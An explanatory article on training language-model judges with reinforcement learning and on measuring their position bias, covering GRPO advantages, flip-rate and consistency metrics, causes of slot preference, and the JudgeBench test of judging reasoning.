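# Training language models to judge reasoning by reinforcement learning, and their sensitivity to the order of answers

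## How language models judge, and how reinforcement learning trains them to

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM judge is such a model used to grade or compare what other models have written. Developers use judges to evaluate finished models and also during training, where another model learns from the judge's verdicts. Human graders are still the standard against which judges are measured, but they are slow and expensive.

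Since 2025 several research groups have used reinforcement learning to train language models as judges. The model writes many attempts at a judgement, a rule scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. These judges reason in writing before they give a verdict. They matter most where the answers are long and technical, but their verdict on such answers often changes when the same two answers swap places, which is a well-known fault. Training can reduce this fault without making a judge any better at telling sound reasoning from unsound.

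### One judgement, from prompt to verdict

*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a small judge model built at Salesforce and prints its full prompt. The prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge of answers from two AI assistants, A and B, to look for mistakes, and to choose the answer that reaches the correct result by the soundest reasoning. It also tells the model to disregard the answers' order, length and formatting. The model must write an explanation first and then a verdict, either that A is better or that B is better. The user's question comes next, followed by the two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B.

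One of their printed examples uses a problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It asks for the sum of all integer bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. Both answers rewrite the numerals as b + 7 and 9b + 7, set 9b + 7 = k(b + 7), and try successive values of k. Answer A stops at k = 7, where b = 21, and gives 21. Answer B goes on to k = 8, finds b = 49 as well, and gives 70.

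The judge outputs a critique of two short paragraphs, then a verdict for B. According to the critique, A wrongly concludes that 21 is the only valid base, while B finds both. This is correct, because 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 must divide 56, and the only bases above 9 that qualify are 21 and 49. But the critique treats B's list as complete without giving any such argument.

A pairwise judge sees two responses together, as here. In *J1*, a study from Meta, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the task as a mapping from (x, a, b) to (t, y), where x is the instruction, a and b are the responses, t is the judge's reasoning and y is the verdict. A pointwise judge sees one response and maps (x, a) to (t, s), where s is a score, in their case between 0 and 10. A listwise judge receives many responses in one prompt and ranks them.

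These formats differ in how many calls to the judge they need and in how they fail. Scoring twenty responses pointwise takes twenty calls, while comparing every pair takes 190, or 380 in both orders. Sorting algorithms normally need far fewer comparisons, but they assume consistent preferences, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The same paper says pairwise judging agrees better with humans because each response gives the judge a reference for assessing the other. However, pairwise verdicts depend more on wordiness and tone and are open to position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because of its position in the prompt. Pointwise scores cannot depend on the order of two responses, but they can tie, and responses written to fool the judge succeed more easily. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges*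 (2024) notes that the formats can also disagree, since a judge may score one response 5 and another 4 but not prefer the first in a direct comparison.

A scalar reward model does a similar job by other means. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual construction: take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number r instead of a next token. The training data are pairs in which a person has marked the preferred response. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

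P(response 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences. To compare two responses, the user scores each separately with the reward model and picks the one with the higher score. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for both pairwise judges and reward models, evaluates the reward models this way. Because a reward model writes no text, it cannot give reasons for people to check or use more computation on a harder case by reasoning for longer, as an LLM judge can.

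### From chat to proofs

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" and was the first systematic study of the practice. Existing benchmarks had short, checkable answers, but people mostly asked chatbots open questions with no reference answer. Zheng and colleagues therefore built MT-Bench, which has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, roleplay and maths. They also ran Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They then measured how often GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, agreed with the human votes.

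On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 as a pairwise judge agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, and the experts agreed with one another in 81%. Those figures exclude ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. When ties were included and the changed verdicts were counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with humans in 66% of cases, compared with 63% between two humans and 33% by chance. On either count, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and this made the method popular.

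GPT-4 was worse at judging maths. Zheng and colleagues gave it ten maths questions with two answers each, in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 judgements it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. One question asks for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 gave the correct total, $280, when asked separately to solve the problem. But when asked to judge answers of $115 and $295, it listed the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, added them up to $295, and declared the second answer right. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging cut the failures to 6 in 20. Having it answer in a separate call, then including that answer in the judging prompt as a reference, cut them to 3 in 20.

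GPT-4 is long out of date and twenty judgements is a small sample, so the cause of the errors matters more than their number. The model could solve the problem, but a wrong answer in the prompt led it to make mistakes in its own working. This rarely happens when a model judges chat replies. One reply about business etiquette in Japan can be somewhat fuller or clearer than another, and a reader can judge them fairly from a general impression. In a proof or a long calculation, one false step can invalidate an answer that looks excellent everywhere else. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) explicitly contrasts open-ended preference judgements with the grading of worked solutions, which depends on logical validity, missing intermediate steps and fine decisions about partial credit. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) observes that multiple-choice questions avoid these difficulties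 because they have few possible answers.

Expert graders also need a lot of time for such work. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading. Their scale gave 0.25 to a proof with a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 to one with a minor flaw in exposition. They had to give full marks to any complete proof, even if it took a different route from the reference solution. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted subtle errors in them, each worth a known deduction. A grader who judged by general appearance would pass most of the altered solutions.

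### Learning from written examples

Prompting does not change a model's parameters. To get a better judge, developers adjust those parameters, and until recently they mostly did this by training the model on finished texts.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good outputs and adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of those outputs more probable. For a judge, the output is a critique followed by a verdict. Few developers have thousands of expert critiques, so they usually use critiques from a larger "teacher" model. To build an SFT judge for comparison with their own, Xu and colleagues sampled 20 judgements per prompt from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained the student on ones whose verdict matched the known label. The student learns to imitate the teacher, and Xu and colleagues suspect that this limits how well the student can judge,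 because the teacher is itself a fairly weak judge of reasoning.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, learns from pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, for the same prompt. For a judge these can be a critique that ends in the right verdict and another that ends in the wrong one. DPO minimises

−log σ( β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) )

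Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to the preferred and the rejected output, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. Each update makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The method needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

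*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the reinforcement learning method described below, compares training methods by where their texts come from. SFT and standard DPO use a collection fixed in advance, so as the model changes, it may start making mistakes that the collection doesn't contain. Reinforcement learning instead uses new outputs from the current model.

### Why a verdict suits reinforcement learning

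Each new output needs a score, and finding a source for the scores is the main practical problem. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards from a learned model, which introduces its own errors, from rewards computed by a rule, such as a check of a final answer. Rule-based rewards are called verifiable rewards. They do not suit essays and advice, but they suit pairwise verdicts, which have only two possible values. If the developer knows which response is better, a rule can score the verdict by comparing the judge's letter with the correct one. Whitehouse and colleagues give 1 for the correct verdict and 0 otherwise. When a problem has a known result, the developer can get the label by pairing a solution that reaches that result with one that does not.

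The judge writes its own reasoning, and training reinforces the reasoning that tends to come before correct verdicts, so nobody has to supply example critiques. Xu and colleagues give this as a main reason for choosing reinforcement learning over imitating a teacher.

The two-valued verdict also has a drawback: a judge that guesses between A and B is right half the time, and then earns the same reward as a judge that found the error. A model that guesses at the AIME problem will almost never hit on 70, so a correct answer is decent evidence of correct work. The reward also arrives only at the end, so a critique of several hundred tokens receives one number, with no indication of which sentences made the verdict right or wrong. Pan and colleagues call this sparsity the root of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which steps led to the outcome.

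### Group relative policy optimisation

Reinforcement learning for judges mostly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO simplifies an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, often as large as the judge, to predict how much reward to expect at each token, and compares the output's reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each output's reward with the average for several outputs sampled from the same prompt.

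1. Take a batch of prompts and keep a copy of the current model, the "old policy". ("Policy" is the usual word for the model in training.)
2. For each prompt, sample a group of G complete outputs, or rollouts, from the old policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt, Xu and colleagues 32, Whitehouse and colleagues 5.
3. Give every rollout i a reward rᵢ. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model for this step; for judges, the comparison with the label takes its place.
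4. Compute each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards). Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage.
5. Update the model so that tokens from rollouts with positive advantage become more probable and tokens from rollouts with negative advantage less probable. Then return to step 1.

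Two devices keep the update in step 5 from going too far. The first is clipping. For each token, GRPO divides its probability under the updated model by its probability under the old policy, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Once the ratio passes a set limit in the rewarded direction, moving it further brings no further gain. Xu and colleagues set the limit at 0.2 above or below a ratio of 1. If a token started with probability 0.10, the gain therefore stops growing above 0.12 for a good rollout and below 0.08 for a bad one. Moves in the wrong direction still count in full, so training can correct them.

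The second device is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's token probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, usually the one training began with. The penalty's weight varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and Xu and colleagues used 0.0001. Whitehouse and colleagues used 0.01 for their 8-billion-parameter judge and no penalty for their 70-billion-parameter judge, to let it explore more.

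Suppose a judge produces eight rollouts on one pair of answers and six of them name the better response. With a reward of 1 or 0, the mean is 6/8 = 0.75. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.433. A correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.577, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.732. Six times 0.577 balances twice 1.732, so the pushes up and down cancel over the group. Other splits of the eight work out like this:

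| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.646 | −0.378 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.732 | −0.577 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.000 | −1.000 |
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.433 | +0.577 | −1.732 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.378 | −2.646 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | none |

The rarer result always gets the stronger update. On a hard pair, the update mostly reinforces the occasional success, and on an easy pair it mostly suppresses the occasional mistake. GRPO responds only to differences in reward within a group, so the advantages would be the same if the correct rollouts had earned 1.5 and the wrong ones 1.0.

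When all eight rollouts earn the same reward, the rewards therefore contribute nothing to the update. If all eight are correct, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats this as undefined, while *DAPO* (2025), a paper on large-scale reinforcement learning, counts it as an advantage of zero. Either way, only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on that prompt. The same happens when all eight are wrong, even though the judge has much to learn on a pair it always gets wrong.

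Such groups are common. If each rollout is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all G rewards are the same with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight rollouts that is under 1% at p = 0.5, 10% at p = 0.75 and 66% at p = 0.95, so the share of these groups grows as the model improves. The share is larger when groups are smaller. With five rollouts, it is 24% at p = 0.75. To avoid such groups, *DAPO* proposes dynamic sampling, in which the trainer keeps drawing prompts and discards every group that is all right or all wrong, until the batch contains only mixed groups. The trainer still has to generate rollouts for the discarded prompts, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, though in *DAPO*'s own experiment training reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling. Xu and colleagues did not use *DAPO*'s refinements in their training.

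Idle groups waste computation, and when training a judge they can also leave a fault uncorrected. A judge that always picks the first response earns 1 on all eight rollouts when the better response comes first, and 0 on all eight when it comes second. If each order forms its own group, the rewards within each group are identical, so GRPO does not change the habit.

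## Measuring position bias

A judge that always picks the first response scores 50%, no better than chance, if the better response comes first in half the pairs. It scores 100% if the better response always comes first. One standard way of loading RewardBench, a popular set of preferred and rejected responses, puts every preferred response in slot A, so Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had to shuffle the order before using it in *Reliability without Validity*. Shuffling removes this advantage, but the judge still sees each pair only once. To find out whether a given verdict depended on the order, a tester has to show the judge every pair in both orders.

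### Four outcomes for each pair

Suppose the tester knows which response in each pair is better, and the judge must choose one of the two. Each pair then has one of four outcomes, and a letter can stand for the share of pairs with that outcome:

- R: the judge picks the better response in both orders.
- W: the judge picks the worse response in both orders.
- F: the judge picks whichever response is in the first slot, both times.
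- S: the judge picks whichever response is in the second slot, both times.

Pairs counted under F and S are flips, in which the judge gives the same letter in both orders and so picks a different response each time. For example, a judge that answers "B" in both orders of the AIME pair picks 70 once and 21 once. Zheng and colleagues earlier sorted verdicts into consistent, biased towards the first slot, and biased towards the second, and found that most of their judges favoured the first slot.

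The main measures are calculated from these shares. Consistent accuracy is R, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders. Consistency is R + W, the share on which the judge picks the same response in both orders, right or wrong. The flip rate is the remainder, F + S. Per-order accuracy is the share of single presentations judged correctly, averaged over both orders.

Per-order accuracy has a simple relation to the others. A pair under R contributes two correct verdicts out of two, and a pair under W contributes none. A flipped pair always contributes exactly one, because the favoured slot holds the better response in one order and the worse response in the other. Therefore

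per-order accuracy = (2R + F + S) / 2 = R + (F + S)/2 = consistent accuracy + half the flip rate

Any two of per-order accuracy, flip rate and consistent accuracy determine the third. For example, a judge with 80% per-order accuracy and a 30% flip rate is right in both orders on 65% of pairs, which is its consistent accuracy, and wrong in both orders on 5%.

The identity holds only if the judge must choose a winner and every output is readable. If the judge may declare a tie, some pairs get a tie in one order and a winner in the other, and the tester must decide how to count them. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) puts these pairs in their own category, separate from outright reversals, and counts a tie in both orders as consistent.

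### Noise and direction

A verdict that flips when the answers are swapped may have flipped by chance, because most judges sample their output at random to some degree and may change their verdict even on an identical prompt. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, therefore also measured repetition stability. They gave the judge each prompt several times, took the share of runs that produced the most frequent verdict, and averaged this share over all prompts. A judge that never changes its verdict on a repeated prompt scores 1.

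They used three runs per prompt, which makes the scores look high. With two options, three runs cannot score below 2/3, and a judge that tosses a coin averages 0.75. When two runs agree and one differs, the prompt scores 2/3, a loss of 1/3, but two of the three possible pairings of runs disagree. So the chance that two identical runs disagree is twice the shortfall from 1. A stability of 0.90 sounds high, but it means that the judge contradicts itself on about 20% of repeats. (If ties are possible, the figure can be somewhat lower.)

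Shi and colleagues also introduced preference fairness, which records the direction of the flips. They multiply the number of second-slot flips by their share of all flips, subtract the same product for first-slot flips, and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. The formula looks complicated, but for two-way verdicts it reduces to a subtraction:

preference fairness = (S² − F²) / (F + S) = S − F

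The score is positive when the judge leans towards the second slot and negative when it leans towards the first. Norman and colleagues use a related measure, the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first slot. For two-way verdicts, this is half the absolute value of S − F.

### Four imaginary judges

The table gives the expected results for four judges, each tested on 100 pairs in both orders. Two of the judges can tell which response is better on only 50 of the pairs.

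| Judge | R / W / F / S | Per-order accuracy | Consistent accuracy | Consistency | Preference fairness | Repetition stability (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on every pair | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always picks the first | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% | −1 | 1 |
| Knows 50, guesses the rest | 62.5 / 12.5 / 12.5 / 12.5 | 75% | 62.5% | 75% | 0 | 0.88 |
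| Knows 50, picks the first on the rest | 50 / 0 / 50 / 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% | −0.5 | 1 |

Per-order accuracy is 75% for both judges that reliably judge 50 pairs correctly, although one flips on twice as many pairs as the other, so this metric does not show how often a judge flips. Consistency does not measure correctness, since the judge that picks at random on every pair is as consistent as the one that reliably judges half the pairs correctly and picks the first response on the rest. Repetition stability is perfect for the judge that always picks the first response, even though its choice does not depend on the content of the answers. Preference fairness is zero for a judge that picks at random on every pair, because its flips in the two directions cancel.

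Consistent accuracy is the strictest of these measures, but luck can still raise it. A judge that picks at random, separately in each order, is right both times on a quarter of the pairs it can't evaluate. This is why the judge that picks at random on those pairs scores 12.5 points more than the one that picks the first response on them, although both can evaluate the same 50 pairs.

A fifth judge can also identify the better response in 50 pairs, but in the others it always picks the longer response, which is better half the time. Swapping the order never changes its verdict, so its consistency is 100% and its consistent accuracy is 75%. Training could turn the judge that defaults to the first response into this one. Consistent accuracy would rise from 50% to 75% and the flips would disappear, but per-order accuracy would stay at 75% because the judge would be no better at recognising good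 answers. A gain in consistent accuracy is therefore evidence of better judgement only to the extent that per-order accuracy also rises.

### The early demonstrations

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (May 2023) used GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges to compare the answers that ChatGPT and two smaller open chatbots, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B, gave to 80 questions. They prompted the judge to give two scores from 1 to 10, followed by an explanation, and not to let the order of the responses affect its judgement.

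The order of the answers strongly affected the results. When ChatGPT compared its own answers with Vicuna's, Vicuna won 2.5% of the questions from the first slot and 82.5% from the second, so a developer could have made either model look far better by choosing the order. GPT-4 favored the first slot instead, with Vicuna winning 51.3% of the questions from the first slot and 23.8% from the second. Swapping the order changed the result on 82.5% of the questions with ChatGPT as the judge and on 46.3% with GPT-4.

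The bias was weaker when the answers differed more in quality. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with the weaker Alpaca, swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on only 5% of the questions. Its verdict often depended on the order when it scored the two answers within a point of each other, but usually stayed the same when the scores differed by three points or more.

Wang and colleagues also tried to correct the bias, and measured the results against their own majority vote on the 80 questions. GPT-4 matched this vote on 52.7% of questions with the original prompt and on 56.5% when it had to explain before scoring. Averaging six explained judgements in one order gave 60.9%, and averaging three in each order gave 62.5%. The last two methods both use six judgements per question, and their results differ by little more than one question, so the experiment cannot show that swapping the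 order helps more than repeating the same order. The three human annotators matched the majority vote on 71.7% of questions on average.

### Fifteen judges and the quality gap

These tests used only 80 questions and models that are long obsolete. Shi and colleagues ran a much larger study, in which 15 judges made over 150,000 judgements of answers from about 40 models. They used questions from MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software development tasks, and compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The table shows some of their results on MT-Bench. The last column is derived from repetition stability, which they measured on a smaller sample.

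| Judge | Flip rate | Preference fairness | Repetition stability | Identical runs that disagree, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | +0.02 | 0.97 | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | +0.01 | 0.96 | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | −0.12 | 1.00 | about 0% |
| o1-mini | 24% | −0.04 | 0.90 | 20% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41% | +0.32 | 0.93 | 14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43% | +0.18 | 0.89 | 22% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not random variation. This is convincing for GPT-4o, which almost never changed its verdict on a repeated prompt but changed it on 24% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. The evidence is much weaker for o1-mini, which has the same flip rate. If two identical runs disagree up to 20% of the time, noise alone could account for most of its flips.

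The direction of a judge's bias also changed with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but leaned towards the second slot on DevBench, with a preference fairness of +0.22. GPT-4 moved the other way, from +0.02 to −0.13. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on only 23% of the DevBench pairs and scored +0.75, meaning nearly all its flips favoured the second slot. Adding a third answer made weak judges much less consistent. GPT-3.5-Turbo's consistency fell from 0.70 with two answers to 0.34 with three, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.76 to 0.68.

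On DevBench, consistency counts only valid judgements, so a high score can be misleading when many attempts fail. Gemini 1.5 Flash has the highest consistency of all the judges, 0.92, but 96% of its attempts failed, for instance because the prompt was too long or the output did not follow the required format. Its score is therefore based on only 4% of its attempts.

Shi and colleagues used regression to test several possible causes of the bias at once. The family of the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the type of task all helped predict consistency, while the length of the question or the answers made almost no difference. On more than half of the MT-Bench pairs, at most three of the 15 judges disagreed with the most common verdict. Position bias was more common on the pairs that divided the judges.

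Shi and colleagues' best-known finding is that judges flip more when two answers are close in quality. This is plausible and agrees with Wang and colleagues, but some of the correlation would appear even if true quality had no effect on flipping. Shi and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so they used the judges' own verdicts. They calculated a model's win rate against the baseline, counting every flip as half a win, and defined the quality gap as the distance of this win rate from 50%. Flips therefore push the measured gap towards zero. If a judge flips on 60% of pairs, the measured gap cannot exceed 20 points, however much the answers differ in quality. The 2023 comparison of Vicuna's two opponents is less exposed to this problem because the researchers compared flip rates across two different pairs of models.

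### Newer judges

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and measured flips for 17 of them. The average flip rate on MT-Bench was 9.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the strongest models at the time, had flip rates of 3.5% and 3.8%. The researchers switched off or restricted the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the models might do better or worse when reasoning at length. Most of the judges flipped more often on harder material.

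Their results show why repeating a comparison is no substitute for swapping the answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the most repeatable verdicts of the 17 judges, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the highest flip rate on MT-Bench, 18.9%. MiniMax M2.7 flipped almost as often, on 18.1% of pairs, but its reliability was only 0.888. Qwen's flips must therefore come almost entirely from the order, whereas many of MiniMax's could be random variation between runs.

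Norman and colleagues' figures for position bias need more care. They put Qwen's first-slot share 19.2 points away from 50%. With two-way verdicts, this distance could be at most half the flip rate, which is under 10 points for Qwen. Ties are a likely reason for the mismatch, since MT-Bench allows them. If a judge declares many ties, the first slot wins fewer than half of all comparisons even when the order has no influence.

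Much higher flip rates still occur in 2026. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* reports results for four judges on 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to choose a winner, their flip rates ranged from 24% for the open model GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Random choices would give a flip rate of 50%, so DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the same slot in both orders slightly more often than chance.

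### Separating preference from position

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, treat a verdict as the sum of two influences. Let θ be the judge's preference for response A over response B, and β its pull towards the first slot. The log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the judge picks A over B are then

2θ + 2β when A comes first, and 2θ − 2β when A comes second.

A tester who uses only one order measures θ + β and cannot separate θ from β. Testing both orders separates them, because adding the two results cancels β and subtracting them cancels θ. Suppose the odds that a judge prefers A are 9 to 1 when A comes first and 1 to 1 when A comes second. Without any position effect, the odds would be 3 to 1. Putting A first multiplies these odds by three, and putting it second divides them by three.

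Zhang and colleagues applied this model to three judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The judges had to answer with a single letter for A, B or a tie, and gave no explanation. The temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, was zero. All three judges compared the same summaries, so their counts are comparable:

| Judge | Flips to first slot | Flips to second slot | Tie in one order only | Estimated β | Odds of picking the second of two equal summaries |
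|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.11 | 1.2 to 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | −0.57 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −2.35 | 110 to 1 |

The last column is calculated from β and excludes ties. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's estimated bias is small enough to be consistent with no bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first once. Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining several judges lets opposing biases cancel, but all three judges here lean the same way, so combining them could reduce the bias but not cancel it.

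These numbers describe a judge with a particular prompt and task, and the same model can behave quite differently elsewhere. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on only 12.3% of pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions, the opposite of its lean on SummEval. The sample is small, but a split this uneven would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.024). In the same paper, GPT-4.1-mini's total was more balanced, at 17 of 29, but it leaned significantly towards one slot on most individual questions. Zhang and colleagues assign each judge a single β for all pairs, a simplification that is useful within one dataset but does not carry over to another.

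### Why judges favour a slot

Most explanations of position bias start with the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer uses attention to determine how much each token draws on the others. Language models use causal attention, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The judge therefore processes the first answer without reference to the second, but can draw on the first when it processes the second. As a result, it processes the two answers differently even if they are identical.

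*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that the influence of early tokens accumulates as information passes through many layers of causal attention. Position encodings, which represent how far apart tokens are, can counteract this, because common types weaken attention over long distances and so favour recent text. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) describes the same bias towards recent text, along with the "attention sink", models' tendency to give the first tokens far more attention than their content warrants. In a judge's prompt, however, the first tokens usually belong to the instructions, so an attention sink does not obviously favour the first answer.

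This theory explains how order can matter, but it does not predict which slot the model will favour, because the pulls towards early and recent text could produce a bias in either direction, depending on which is stronger. Removing the position encodings would not be enough to end the bias. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models without them and found that they still tracked position. They suspect that causal attention lets a model estimate how many tokens precede the current one.

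The best experimental evidence comes from changing both causal attention and position encoding. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let the answers attend to each other in both directions and ordered them by the model's own attention values instead of their order in the prompt. Without further training, this made the output independent of the order of the answers and improved performance on judging and other tasks. The result shows that the bias reaches the verdict through these two components. It leaves open why a judge uses information about order, because removing that information would stop the judge from favouring a slot whatever the reason. Nearly all leading models contain both components, yet some judges are strongly biased and others hardly at all, so differences in training and in the prompt probably matter too.

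The judge may instead prefer a label, regardless of position. The usual test always labels the first response A, so a preference for the letter A produces the same flips as a preference for the first position. Swapping the labels while keeping the order, so that the first response is called B, would separate the two. A judge that prefers the first position would still pick the first response, while one that prefers the letter A would switch to the second.

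*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) provides the closest evidence. In its experiments, judges chose a score from a list of described options, and the order of the options varied. Some judges tended to favour the first option and others the last. This suggests that position itself can matter, but a list of possible grades is quite different from two long answers, and the result does not rule out a preference for the letter A or B in pairwise judging.

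## Testing judges on reasoning

Most of the tests described so far used chat replies or summaries, which are usually judged by human preference. That is a poor standard for long technical answers. *JudgeBench* warns that crowd workers short of time may favour whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. A test of judging reasoning therefore needs labels that do not depend on preference, and pairs in which the correct answer does not also look better than the wrong one.

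An answer's style can still mislead recent models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 without reasoning on RM-Bench, a test set that varies the style of right and wrong answers. The model's accuracy fell by 11.3 points when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

### Building pairs that style cannot separate

*JudgeBench* starts from questions with known answers. The tester samples many answers to each question from one strong model and checks each against the answer key, or runs the program if the task is coding. The tester then discards questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and takes one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining question. The correct one counts as better.

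Sampling both answers from one model is less simple than taking them from different models, but it largely removes clues that could affect the judge's choice. When the answers come from different models, the weaker model's mistakes are often easy to spot, and each model has a recognisable style that could give the answer away. Judges also tend to favour text they wrote themselves. The filter then makes the pairs hard. *JudgeBench* argues that if a model answers a question correctly only some of the time, it will also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

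A judge should first prefer responses that address the question, then those that are correct, and should consider style only when responses are equal on both counts. For example, if the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", the wrong answer "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question.

This procedure still leaves some shortcuts. An automatic checker may reject a correct answer because of its format, and a judge could then pick the "better" response from the format alone. *JudgeBench* therefore also used GPT-4o-mini to check every answer, and dropped those on which the two checks disagreed. Length is another possible clue, so when Xu and colleagues built a larger test by the same method, they sampled 20 answers per question and kept the correct and incorrect answers closest in length.

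The method puts the model that wrote the answers at a disadvantage. GPT-4o wrote all the answers in *JudgeBench*, so the researchers built another 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to measure this effect. Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on Sonnet's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%), so Sonnet's pairs are probably harder in general.

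### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* has 350 pairs. The largest group, 154 pairs, tests knowledge with university-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten options. Another 98 pairs test reasoning, for example with logic puzzles, and 56 test competition mathematics. The reasoning and mathematics pairs come from LiveBench, a benchmark with new questions every month. The last 42 pairs use programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

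The score is consistent accuracy, except that a judge also earns credit if it picks the correct answer in one order and declares a tie in the other. A tie in both orders counts as wrong.

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a short prompt that asked only for a preference. The paper describes this as no better than random guessing, which is too harsh, because a judge that guessed separately for each order of the answers would score only 25%.

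A reward model's choice does not depend on the order of the answers, so chance for it is 50%. In the paper, the best reward model tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 64.3% despite being much smaller, but that score is far closer to chance for a reward model than for a pairwise judge. On the coding pairs, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%.

The test is also small, which makes its scores imprecise. A score near 50% has a margin of error of about five points on 350 pairs and about 15 points on the 42 coding pairs.

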